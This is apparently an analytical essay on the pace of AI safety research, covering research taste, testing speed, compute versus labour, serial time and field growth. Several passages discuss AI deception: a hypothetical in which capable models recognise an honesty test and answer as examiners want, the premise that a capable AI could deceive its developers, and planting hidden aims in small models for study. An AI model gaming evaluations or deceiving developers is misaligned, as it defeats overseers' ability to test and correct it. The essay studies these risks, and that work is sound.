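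The AI Futures Model treats a project's overall taste as the average taste of its researchers, which probably understates the importance of the best ones. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, objected that the top 0.3 percent probably contribute more than their share because they set directions for everyone else. The survey for the 2025 forecast offers some support, since on one reading it implies that a laboratory made up entirely of top researchers would be 2.5 times as productive as a real one, and 6.25 times as productive as one made up entirely of median researchers. A real laboratory would then be 2.5 times as productive as an all-median one, whereas averaging a lognormal distribution with the model's spread gives a ratio of only 1.09. The comparison is loose, because productivity involves more than taste, but the gap is large.

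The model extends the same scale far beyond the human range to cover AIs that do research. An AI nine standard deviations above the median would pick experiments about 50 times as valuable as the median researcher's. Kwa has said he has no idea whether that is right, and it's hard to see how anyone could know at present.

Research taste may not need its own parameter. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa replaces the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters with eight and leaves taste out. He regards early research taste as continuous with the planning that coding already involves. In the median case, his model still predicts that AI will automate more than 99 percent of AI research and development by 2032. But he uses it only to forecast when that happens, because superhuman taste could make later progress much faster than the model predicts.

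Another problem with applying T × X to safety research is that a lognormal quantity is never zero, so in the model even the worst researcher makes some progress and more experiments always help. This is reasonable for training algorithms, where a trial run shows whether a change saves compute. But in safety research, a whole line of work may contribute nothing because r is close to zero.

### Can researchers recognise good research?

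In one simulation of AI takeoff, a team with taste T draws T possible experiments at random and runs the best one. If the experiments' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a team with taste 4 runs experiments worth 0.8 on average, compared with 0.5 for a team with taste 1. If only one experiment in 100 is worth anything, the team with taste 4 finds a valuable one 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for the team with taste 1. So taste matters most where useful experiments are rare, as they may well be in safety research, provided that the team can tell which experiment is best.

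Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE* (2026), tested how far safety researchers agree about which research proposals are better. Ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, scored 135 proposals written by an AI model. When they scored alone, they agreed on which of two proposals for the same question was better 53 percent of the time, hardly more than chance. Pairs of researchers then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Agreement was 68 percent among the revised judgements they were highly confident in. It was an estimated 77 percent on a final set of 92 pairs of proposals, chosen because one researcher saw a clear difference between the two. The best AI model matched the researchers' preferences on 60 percent of those pairs.

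Research taste could still be real despite these results. The proposals had all come through the same filters, so many may have been about equally good, and in 17 percent of the disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal. The percentages are also rough because the study included only ten researchers. But the study measured only whether researchers prefer the same proposals. Even strong agreement wouldn't show that their judgments are accurate, since they could share a preference for unproductive work.

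The reasons for disagreement may be more informative than the rates. The most common identified reason, behind 23 percent of disagreements, was different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave. Another 21 percent came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. So experienced people disagree about r even for practical, well-specified projects, and r is the factor their own experiments are least likely to correct.

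### A precise method with the wrong target

Suppose a group measures honesty by asking a model whether its last statement was true. The test takes minutes, the results are precise, and in small models the answers are a good indicator of whether the model is trying to deceive. The group finds training methods that steadily improve the score. But more capable models recognise the question and give the answer examiners want, so none of the improvement carries over to them.

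In this case i and e are high but r is zero, so method quality comes out as zero, which is correct. But the group can't tell that r is zero from its own results, which look equally good whether or not the measure carries over. It has to estimate r in some other way, and the estimate will usually be above zero. The expected progress per test can then be misleading, as a comparison of two invented methods shows.

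| | Fast proxy | Slow, direct method |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the work is relevant (r) | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of success per test, if relevant | 5% | 10% |
| Tests in two years | 480 | 48 |
| Expected useful results | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Chance of at least one useful result | 10% | 50% |

Per test, the direct method is ten times as good, but the proxy allows ten times as many tests, so the expected results are equal. Yet the direct method is five times as likely to produce anything useful, because tests that rest on one assumption can all fail together. If s is the chance of success per test when the work is relevant, the chance of at least one useful result is

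r × (1 − exp(−svT))

which is never more than r. A group that depends on one method should therefore look at r separately before multiplying everything together.

Under Steinhardt's rule, the group should test the assumption first. Suppose it can find out for certain in one month whether the proxy carries over, and will switch to the direct method if it doesn't. Its chance of a useful result in two years is then about 55 percent, assuming the relevance of one method is independent of the other's. That is slightly better than using the direct method from the start, and far better than the 10 percent chance from relying on the proxy without testing it.

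A less reliable check may be worth nothing. If it catches only half of the proxies that will fail, a pass raises r from 10 percent to 18 percent. The direct method is still the better choice, so the group would do the same thing whatever the result. A pass would justify staying with the proxy only if the check caught about nine in ten of the proxies that will fail.

Trying the proxy on the strongest model available is the obvious check, but it can't detect failures that appear only in more capable models. A failure story of Christiano's kind doesn't have that limit, and in this example one is easy to find by asking what a model would do if it recognised the question.

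## How fast ideas can be tested

The proxy's advantage in that example was its testing speed, v, which depends on how many tests are in progress at once, n, and how many months each one takes, d:

v = n / d

A group with 20 four-month tests in progress finishes five a month on average, and so does a group with five one-month tests. The formula gives both groups the same chance of success. But in two years the second group gets 24 rounds of results, each of which can shape the next round, while the first gets six. At the extreme, a group could start 120 two-year tests together and still average five a month, but it would get all its results at the deadline.

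Money usually increases the number of parallel experiments (n) more easily than it shortens each one (d). Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report on whether AI progress could accelerate without more hardware, describes two separate obstacles: a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of AI could take months. According to the report, better algorithms should ease both, since they have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past.

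### What a test has to wait for

Suppose a test takes ten working days: three to prepare the data and write and debug the code, four to run the test and three to interpret the results. If AI did the first step instantly, the test would still take seven days, so testing speed would rise by 43 percent. In a note on AI's value to Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) argues that the gain from faster coding depends on how much code matters compared with thinking, writing, experiments and communication, and on whether these activities can replace one another. METR's simplest model is the Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. If the power for code is 0.3, eight times as much code gives 8^0.3, or 1.9 times the value. This gain is larger than 43 percent because in this model researchers can shift towards work that uses more code and less of everything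 else.

Tests also need compute. In another note, METR (2026) had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest. Experiments made up around 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most attempts, although METR thinks its setup was wasteful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs.

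More compute doesn't help if the experiments are badly designed. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) gave an AI research agent faster chips and found no consistent improvement. The average score of its papers went from 4.51 to 4.26, and the paper blames the agent's experiment design. (An automated reviewer gave these scores, and such reviewers rated AI-written papers more generously than people did.)

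Access to strong models also limits how fast ideas can be tested. Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that testing whether an algorithm works at the scale of the largest models takes enough compute for a training run of that size, which few organisations have. Safety researchers can often manage with less because they can study a model that somebody else has trained, but only if the developer gives them access. If a developer replaces its best model every six months and outsiders get access after two months, they have four months to study each model before it is out of date, so they can't finish a five-month test in time.

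Noise makes tests longer. A NanoGPT training run takes less than two minutes, but the times vary, so people have to average many runs. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress on the contest, but METR retested the final versions they produced and found no improvement. If times vary with a standard deviation of 1 percent, a group needs about 16 runs of each version, or about an hour of training, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 1 percent improvement. Detecting a quarter of a percent improvement takes 16 times as long, or about 17 hours. For the largest models, METR notes, the effect of a change to training may not be clear until a company has spent millions of dollars on compute.

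Some behaviour also takes a long time to appear. If it is rare but can happen at any moment, researchers can run many copies of a system side by side. Ruling out a hazard of 0.01 a month takes 300 months of trouble-free running, which 300 copies can complete in one month. But if an agent begins to misbehave only after six months on the same project, no number of copies running for a month will reveal the problem. In that case d is at least six months, however much the group spends.

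### Can researchers replace compute?

A group short of chips might make up for it with more people, who could design experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. Sceptics reply that ideas eventually need testing in experiments that use a lot of compute. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. Here, σ is the percentage by which firms increase their compute per worker when the price of labour relative to compute rises by 1 percent.

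Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made what they describe as the first estimate of σ for leading AI companies. They combine research compute K and labour L into effective research effort F:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ lies between 0 and 1. If σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and enough extra labour can raise F without limit. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of compute puts a ceiling on F. At exactly 1, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas, which has no ceiling. (The AI Futures Model's value of ρ, −0.155, corresponds to a σ of 0.87.)

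If companies always buy the cheapest mix of compute and labour, the function implies that

ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/p)

where w is the wage and p is the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took staff numbers from a business database, wages from company accounts and job advertisements, and compute prices from the cost of renting chips.

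The first version gave a σ of 2.58, meaning that compute and labour are strong substitutes. The second version replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute it used for training models, and gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

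The two versions differ because chips became much cheaper relative to wages while training runs became much larger. Companies bought far more compute per employee as its price fell, which looks like substituting compute for labour. But the cost of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, and companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests they couldn't do without the experiments.

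Neither estimate is solid, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. In the second version, as they acknowledge, this assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so the estimate depends entirely on how staff numbers moved with prices and training compute. The ratio is also hard to reconcile with the 90 percent figure that Cunningham and colleagues cite. An error in the ratio would change the estimates only if the true ratio had changed over time.

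Whitfill and Wu say their results are qualitatively similar in every check they tried, but this is true only of the second version, which always gave a σ close to or below zero. The first version gave a σ of 1.49 for the years from 2020 and 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices, though the 0.89 estimate is too imprecise to rule out 1 or slightly more.

### Later evidence

Ho and Whitfill estimated that 59 to 75 percent of research spending at leading AI companies goes on compute. They used a central figure of about two thirds, which in a competitive market means that 1 percent more compute raises research effort by about two thirds of a percent. That leaves a third for labour, so doubling the number of researchers would multiply research effort by only 1.26. However, this calculation uses the Cobb-Douglas function, which assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution between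 compute and labour, is 1.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1. Sceptics had used an estimate for US manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. With equal weights on the two inputs, that value would limit AI software progress to about six times its present speed, even with unlimited superhuman researchers. The post argues that such a low limit is implausible, and that the real input is the number of experiments, which grows without new chips when algorithms become more efficient.

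A small experiment gives weak evidence that AI researchers can substitute thinking for compute. *TasteVal* (2026) made a version of Claude Opus 5 keep thinking between experiments until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) or the current experiment had finished. It then used compute 1.38 times as efficiently, at a 53 percent higher total cost. The 95 percent interval for the efficiency ratio is 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have improved efficiency.

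In September 2026, Cunningham and eight co-authors, including Whitfill and Wu, called Whitfill and Wu's earlier findings inconclusive. They say the best test would give teams random amounts of labour and compute, but this is expensive. A cheaper test is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the third answer equals the product of the first two. If managers said 1.3, 1.4 and 2, the third answer would be higher than the product of the first two, 1.82, so labour and compute would be complements.

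The table shows how much research effort grows in each case if compute stays fixed. It gives compute and labour equal weight, except in the row for Ho and Whitfill.

| Basis | σ | Ten times the labour | A hundred times the labour | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, raw compute | 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | none |
| Ho and Whitfill, two thirds of the weight on compute | 1 | 2.2 | 4.6 | none |
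| Forethought, low end of likely range | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| US manufacturing | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| Whitfill and Wu, near-frontier experiments | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### What this means for safety research

A safety group that might grow tenfold needs to know whether σ is close to zero, but not its precise value. Tenfold growth at least doubles the group's research effort in every row but the last.

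If σ is well above zero, a safety group can test ideas faster by hiring, and universities and nonprofits with few chips can contribute substantially. If σ is close to zero, new staff would mostly wait for chips, and testing speed would depend on how much compute companies give to safety research. A constant share might not be enough. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the number of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and the compute used for training grows four- to fivefold. At those rates, a constant share of the chips would let safety researchers run 18 to 34 percent fewer near-frontier tests each year.

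All this evidence comes from capability research. Safety tests vary a lot in how much compute they need, since questioning an existing model takes much less than retraining a large one. How fast safety ideas can be tested probably depends on whether results from small models carry over to large ones.

The evidence from capability research is mixed on that too. Forethought points out that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years without slowing algorithmic progress. But a team from the University of Chicago's XLab reports in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from a few changes that help more at larger scales. There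 is even less reason to expect results from small models to carry over in safety research, since some dangerous behaviour may not exist in small models at all.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, argues that developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run an AI that could kill everyone if it were misaligned. A stronger claim, that the most important failures can't be tested before they matter, needs several premises:

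1. Some failures appear only in an AI that is capable enough to cause a catastrophe. A weaker one may be unable to deceive its developers, or may have nothing to gain from it.
2. Tests on weaker systems, or in settings that the AI recognises as tests, don't reveal those failures or anything similar enough to learn from.
3. When a capable AI first gets the chance to do irreversible harm, a failure may be fatal, so nobody can learn from it and try again.

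The method therefore has to work without anyone having tested it on the failures that matter most. The first premise is plausible. The third depends on how well developers can contain an AI and on whether there is only one critical try. Some people who lean towards Paul Christiano's view think less capable AIs could help postpone the point at which misalignment becomes fatal.

Christiano rejects the second premise. He agrees that developers must get the first critical try right, but says that Yudkowsky often goes from this to claiming that nobody can learn anything about alignment beforehand. Solving a scientific problem without experiments would be incredibly hard, but Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot from them. They have toy models of alignment failures, standards for interpretability that they can't yet meet, and unanswered theoretical questions. He accepts that nothing forces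 developers to solve the problem before they go ahead. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but has a smaller effect on the scientific one.

Researchers can learn from failures they produce on purpose. They can plant a hidden aim in a small model, or test parts of a system separately with harmless stand-ins for the dangerous parts. Whether the lessons carry over depends on their relevance, r. The second premise is, in effect, that r is close to zero for the failures that matter most.

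John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has a different objection to relying on experiments. If people treat an AI as a black box, trying things and seeing what goes wrong, they find only the problems visible from outside. He thinks there are many others that no amount of such testing would find. He says the value of extra time for this testing soon levels off, although time still helps researchers build mathematical tools for looking inside the box.

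One critic replied that extra time is valuable as long as there is some chance that no fatal problem stays hidden forever. Wentworth answered that it would be a miracle if there were no hidden fatal problems.

### Visible and invisible failures

A simple model helps to separate these positions. Suppose tests can reveal a share a of all failures, and find each of those at a constant rate λ. After T months, the share of all failures that tests have found is

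a × (1 − exp(−λT))

If a is 80 percent and λ is 0.1 a month, tests find 56 percent of all failures in 12 months and 73 percent in 24. Doubling the testing speed doubles λ, which has the same effect as doubling the time, but neither can raise the share of failures found above 80 percent.

If missing a single failure could be fatal, the important quantity is the chance of finding them all. Suppose there are five failures, and whether one is visible doesn't depend on whether the others are.

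| Visible share | Months of testing | Failures found | Chance of finding all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12 | 56% | 5% |
| 80% | 24 | 73% | 20% |
| 80% | 48 | 79% | 31% |
| 80% | unlimited | 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 24 | 82% | 37% |
| 90% | unlimited | 90% | 59% |

Wentworth's critic is right that time can help a great deal, since a second year quadruples the chance of finding all five. Wentworth's position corresponds to a higher λ and a lower a. If λ were 4 per month, so that a typical visible failure took about a week to find, one month of testing would find 79 percent of all failures, and the next ten years would add about one percentage point.

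Better tools can change a itself, for example if interpretability exposes a hidden aim that never shows in a model's behaviour. Suppose a group could raise a to 90 percent by spending twelve months building a tool, without running tests during that time. With a deadline 24 months away, it would find 63 percent of failures, compared with 73 percent if it tested throughout. With 48 months, it would find 88 percent instead of 79. The tool is worth building if the deadline is more than about 31 months away. Christiano and Wentworth both want to look inside AI systems, so much of their practical disagreement is about how much experiments help in the meantime.

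Assuming a constant λ is probably too optimistic, because some visible failures are much rarer than others. Suppose tests find half of the visible failures at a rate of 0.19 a month and the other half at 0.01, so the average is still 0.1. After two years, the tests have found 48 percent of all failures instead of 73 percent, and after four years only 55 percent. The discovery rate falls from 8 percentage points a month at the start to 0.4 after two years, even though two fifths of the visible failures remain. A group that has stopped finding new failures may therefore still have many left to find, including some that its tests could reveal.

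## Why more researchers cannot fully replace time

A group with many failures left to find can find them sooner by hiring more testers, because testing is parallel work, meaning that different people can do the steps at the same time. Serial work consists of steps that must follow one another, so more people can't shorten it. For example, researchers can't interpret an experiment before it has run or extend a theory before someone has thought of it.

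### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists met the same problem when they tried to speed up programs by adding processors. Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that extra processors help only with the part of a program they can share, so the rest of it limits the gain. His arithmetic also works for staff. If a project has s months of serial work and p months of parallel work at its present size, N times the staff will finish it in

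s + p/N months.

If a 24-month project includes 6 months of work that adding staff cannot speed up, quadrupling the staff cuts the total to 6 + 18/4 = 10.5 months, which is 2.3 times as fast. The project takes 7.8 months with ten times the staff and 6.2 months with a hundred times, and it can't take less than 6 months however many people are added.

Each month saved requires more extra staff than the last. To finish in T months, the project needs p/(T − s) times its present staff. That is 3 times for a 12-month deadline, 9 times for 8 months and 18 times for 7.

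Even these figures overstate the benefit of large teams, because they assume that dividing up the work adds no time. Suppose each additional group the size of the original staff adds a quarter of a month of coordination. The work then finishes soonest, in 10 months, with eight or nine times the original staff. With twenty times the staff, it takes 11.7 months, slightly longer than with four times the staff.

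A larger staff can also do more in the same time, as John Gustafson argued about larger computers in 1988. In the full 24 months, four times the staff could do parallel work that would take the current staff 72 months, instead of 18 months' worth, for instance by testing four times as many models. This helps a lot if safety depends on how many questions researchers investigate, but much less if it depends on how far they get along one line of reasoning.

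### Serial time as the scarce resource

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, thinks that alignment does depend on a few long lines of reasoning. In 2022 he used this to attack a common defence of research that advances both safety and capabilities, which is that it helps alignment more than it helps capabilities and so does good on balance. Gooen and Shovelain's rule of ten units of safety research for each unit of capability research is a defence of this kind. Soares's argument has five premises:

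1. Aligning an AGI takes both parallel and serial work.
2. The serial part is long. Many people can observe current systems at once, but someone may need years alone to rebuild the concepts of a field. Sometimes a new generation has to grow up with a flawed framework before anyone can replace it.
3. Once AGI is close, only a handful of years will remain. Several groups will make the same discoveries, researchers will publish important insights, security will be poor, and somebody will press on regardless.
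4. Research that advances both fields usually buys parallel safety work and pays for it in serial time, by bringing AGI closer.
5. The serial work is the bottleneck.

He concludes that most such research does more harm than good, even when its ratio of safety to capabilities looks favourable.

One toy model assumes that alignment takes 1,000 person-years of work. Researchers can do 900 of these in parallel five-year pieces, for example with 180 people working for five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish. If AGI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer leaves only 24 years, so alignment is certain to fail even if that research also completes all 900 person-years of parallel work.

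The example makes the argument look stronger than it is, because its deadline falls just after the 25 years the work needs. In this model, losing two years would do no harm if AGI were 40 years away, and alignment would fail anyway if AGI were 15 years away. Since nobody knows how long the serial work takes, the harm from losing two years is a lower chance of finishing it before AGI arrives.

Soares supports the second premise with examples from the history of science, such as Einstein's work on general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry. These are good examples of slow conceptual work, but he chose them because they were slow, and alignment may not need such work. He accepts that much alignment research falls between the two extremes. He is also more favourable to theoretical work on the nature of agents, even though it might advance capabilities, because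 he thinks it contributes to the serial part.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, had made an earlier version of the argument. He expected friendly AI to need mathematical insights that build on one another, whereas developers could cobble together an unfriendly AI from many separate pieces and a lot of computing power. More people and chips would therefore help unfriendly AI more. Economic growth supplies both, so slower growth might be good news. (He wasn't recommending that anyone try to slow the economy, which he thought would have little effect and could be risky.)

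Wei Dai, a cryptographer, gave a numerical example of this in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. Suppose unfriendly AI needs 1,000 units of work and gets 10 a year, while friendly AI needs 2,000 and gets one. With no growth, unfriendly AI would take 100 years, during which something could change the outcome. If both kinds of work grow by 5 percent a year, that time shrinks to about 35 years.

In both cases, safety researchers have done 100 units of work when the deadline arrives, because the two kinds of work grow at the same rate. But growth makes the deadline arrive 65 years earlier. If all safety work could be done in parallel, losing those years would matter only because something else might have happened in them. If the work included a chain of insights that took 50 years, however, researchers could not finish it in time.

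Christiano objected that Yudkowsky's argument requires a long list of claims to all be true, which he thought massively improbable. Yudkowsky replied that his main hypothesis was only that safe AI poses insight-heavy problems that don't parallelise well, and he put the odds between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 in favour. Another commenter said that economic growth is a poor guide to research because research is such a small part of the economy. For example, a cold war between America and China could slow growth but speed up AI. Yudkowsky agreed that research was small enough for almost anything to outweigh the effect of growth. This weakens his conclusion about growth but doesn't affect his claim that safety problems are hard to parallelise.

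### When progress depends on luck

In both arguments, a serial step has a roughly fixed length. But some steps take years only because nobody has had the right idea yet, and a second person looking for it raises the chance that somebody finds it.

If the current staff finds the idea at a hazard rate of r per month, N times as many people searching separately will find it at a rate of Nr. The average wait is then 1/(Nr) months, so doubling the number of searchers halves it, however short it already is.

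The same is true if a solution needs k ideas in a fixed order, provided that everyone starts on the next idea as soon as somebody finds the last. The average wait is then k/(Nr), so having to work in order doesn't by itself set a minimum time. A minimum comes from the part of each step that takes just as long with more people, such as running an experiment or waiting for others to understand a new idea. If that takes m months per step, the average total is

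km + k/(Nr),

which is Amdahl's law again, with km as the serial part.

The table compares three projects, each with three sequential steps and an average length of 24 months at present staffing. In the fixed project, each step takes 8 months however many researchers work on it. In the pure search project, each step takes 8 months on average, but its actual length depends entirely on luck. In the mixed project, each step takes 2 fixed months plus an average of 6 months of searching.

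| Project | Staff | Average time | Chance within 12 months | Chance within 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps | Present | 24 months | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed steps | Four times | 24 months | 0% | 0% |
| Pure search | Present | 24 months | 19% | 3% |
| Pure search | Four times | 6 months | 94% | 46% |
| Mixed | Present | 24 months | 8% | 0% |
| Mixed | Four times | 10.5 months | 76% | 0% |

Someone who knows only that such projects take two years on average cannot tell the three cases apart. But quadrupling the staff makes meeting a 12-month deadline very likely under pure search, and makes no difference with fixed steps.

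People have disagreed about which project alignment resembles. Yudkowsky once argued that nobody would find a simple, complete solution in time, because researchers took decades to replace one simple function used in neural networks, the sigmoid, with another, the ReLU. One reader replied that such an insight has a small chance of arriving at any time, so even if it takes decades on average and only years remain, there is still a 10 to 20 percent chance of finding it. Another reader answered that a clean solution would probably need several insights, and the first reader agreed.

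The chance of success depends heavily on how many insights are needed. If each takes 30 years on average at present staffing and five years remain, the chance of finding one is 15 percent, but the chance of finding three is about 1 in 1,500. With ten times as many researchers, these chances rise to 81 percent and 23 percent. Needing several insights is therefore a good reason for pessimism at present staffing, but not for doubting that more researchers would help.

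Ten times the staff may not mean ten times the searchers. Soares has also claimed that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning roughly that several of them together don't equal one better researcher. If that is right, N should count only people who could find the idea themselves, and hiring a hundred others would not shorten the wait.

In a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, one critic of rapid growth argued that large groups drift towards conformity and that many of the best researchers were already busy dealing with newcomers. A supporter of growth replied that there were surprisingly few research agendas, so more people would raise the chance that one of them was right. The critic answered that there were many new groups but almost no new agendas. This was only his impression, but the number of agendas is the right thing to look at, because ten groups pursuing the same agenda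 are closer to one search than to ten.

### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

Economists allow for such duplication in the idea production function, a standard equation in the theory of economic growth:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ

Here A is the stock of ideas (in this case, safety knowledge), dA/dt is its growth rate, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a scaling constant.

The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. (It is unrelated to the rate at which tests find failures, which is often also written as λ.) If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of new ideas. If λ is 0.5, doubling that rate takes four times as many researchers.

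The exponent φ represents the effect of past ideas on new ones. If φ is positive, past ideas help researchers find more, and if it is negative, each new idea takes more work because researchers have already used up the easy ones. The AI Futures Model's equation for software efficiency has the same form, with φ equal to 1 − β.

If the number of researchers L stays constant, progress over T months depends only on L^λ × T, whatever the value of φ. So λ alone determines how many researchers are needed to make up for lost time. To make the same progress in half the time, a field needs twice as many researchers if λ is 1, four times as many if it is 0.5 and about ten times as many if it is 0.3. The function has no minimum time, so enough researchers can make up for any lost year, though each further year lost takes more researchers to replace than the last. It therefore overestimates how much extra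 researchers can speed up research that includes steps of fixed length.

The best-known evidence on φ comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). They treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity. Across industries, products and firms, they find that research effort is rising while productivity is falling sharply. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reported from an earlier version of the paper that research effort must double every 13 years to keep growth constant.

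"Harder to find" here means that it takes more researchers to maintain the same percentage growth. Chip density doubled about 22 times over some 45 years, so the last doubling added millions of times as many transistors per chip as the first. An 18-fold rise in researchers over that period implies a φ of about 0.8 if λ is 1, or about 0.9 if λ is 0.5. Past ideas therefore helped chip designers a great deal, but not quite enough for a constant number of researchers to keep density doubling at the same rate.

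Safety research may be different. On Gan's scale, equal additions to safety knowledge cut the hazard by equal proportions, so the question is whether each halving of the hazard takes more work than the last. We can't learn that from data on chips. Chips also come from a mature industry with an agreed measure of progress, whereas safety research is young and has no such measure. In a young field, easy ideas may remain to be found, and better tools and models may make some problems easier. The evidence from other fields is a good reason not to assume that a constant staff will make constant progress, but we can't use it to set a value of φ for safety, and it is even weaker evidence about λ.

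### Problems of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt starts from ignorance about how hard a problem is, rather than from data. He assumes that a problem has some difficulty D, and that the field solves it once it has spent D resources, with no partial solution before then. Nobody knows D even to within an order of magnitude, by which he means roughly that no tenfold range has more than a 30 percent chance of containing it.

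The simplest way to represent this is to treat every order of magnitude between a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest plausible difficulty y as equally likely. The chance of success by the time the field has spent z is then

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

This formula gives the Global Priorities Project's rule that if the difficulty lies between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, each doubling of total resources adds 7.5 percentage points.

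If the field has spent z units without success, the chance that one more unit solves the problem is 1/(z × ln(y/z)). In the example, one more researcher-year has about a 1 in 6,900 chance after 1,000 without success, and about 1 in 46,000 after 10,000.

Returns to a whole field should follow a similar pattern. Cotton-Barratt imagines a field with many problems whose difficulties range over several orders of magnitude. If the harder problems aren't systematically more valuable, and no single discovery is worth far more than the rest, each doubling of resources leads to about as many solved problems, and about as much benefit, as the last. This is roughly true whether researchers start with the best problems or the easiest ones. If they work on everything at once, returns fall somewhat more slowly.

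A field whose resources grow exponentially therefore makes only linear progress. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of new drug approvals in the United States, which have continued at a roughly steady rate despite exponentially growing resources, though he notes that there may be other causes. Returns may be better in young fields. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler in which the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields and with the square root in young ones. With a square root, four times as many people produce twice the result, as when λ is 0.5. But Cotton-Barratt says that the number of first-rate contributors may be a poor measure of progress.

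Logarithmic returns are a starting estimate for people who know very little about a problem, and any real knowledge of it should change that estimate. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, but increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million would have done almost nothing, since distributing a vaccine to billions of people costs far more. Returns can also be worse than logarithmic. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* points out that if lines of inquiry differ in promise by many orders of magnitude, and researchers can tell fairly reliably which are best, progress approaches a limit, although it looks logarithmic over a substantial range of effort.

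The assumption that no discovery matters far more than the rest is doubtful for alignment. Soares holds nearly the opposite view, that a few conceptual advances account for most of what matters. Cotton-Barratt's model of a single problem fits that view better, but it includes only effort, so it needs a second requirement for serial time.

Suppose a solution needs between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years and between 1 and 100 serial years. Assume that the two requirements are independent and that every order of magnitude within each range is equally likely. A field of 1,000 researchers with ten years left has a 50 percent chance of meeting each requirement, so its chance of success is 25 percent. If the deadline moves two years closer, the chance of having enough serial time falls to 45 percent. To restore its 25 percent chance of success, the field would need 16,400 researcher-years in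 the remaining eight years, so it would have to double its staff immediately.

I chose those ranges for convenience, so the doubling isn't a prediction.

Soares's conclusion is too strong as a general rule, because extra researchers can make up for two lost years in the example. But the number needed rises quickly as more years are lost, and with eight years left, no number of researchers could raise the chance of success above 45 percent.

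### How fast the field is growing

AI safety had about 600 full-time technical researchers and 500 people in non-technical work such as policy, according to a September 2025 count. In 2022, the same author counted 300 technical researchers and 100 non-technical staff. A curve fitted to the technical figures since 2010 grows by 21 percent a year, and extending it would give about 750 technical researchers by autumn 2026.

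These numbers are rough. They cover people at organisations that focus on AI safety, so they leave out many academics and most Chinese groups. The list gives 10 technical staff for one Berkeley centre, but a member put the figure at about 18. It also overcounts in places, since it includes one organisation twice.

Funding is growing much faster. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation, the field's largest funder, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. The estimates for all the funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, a 3.3-fold rise. Many of these estimates are best guesses, some money is counted twice, and two of the funders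 have no figure for 2025.

The table shows what this growth yields if past ideas neither help nor hinder new ones (φ = 0).

| Growth | Result | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff doubles, 2022 to 2025 | Pace of progress | 2.0 times | 1.4 times |
| Staff grows 21% a year for five more years | Pace at the end | 2.6 times | 1.6 times |
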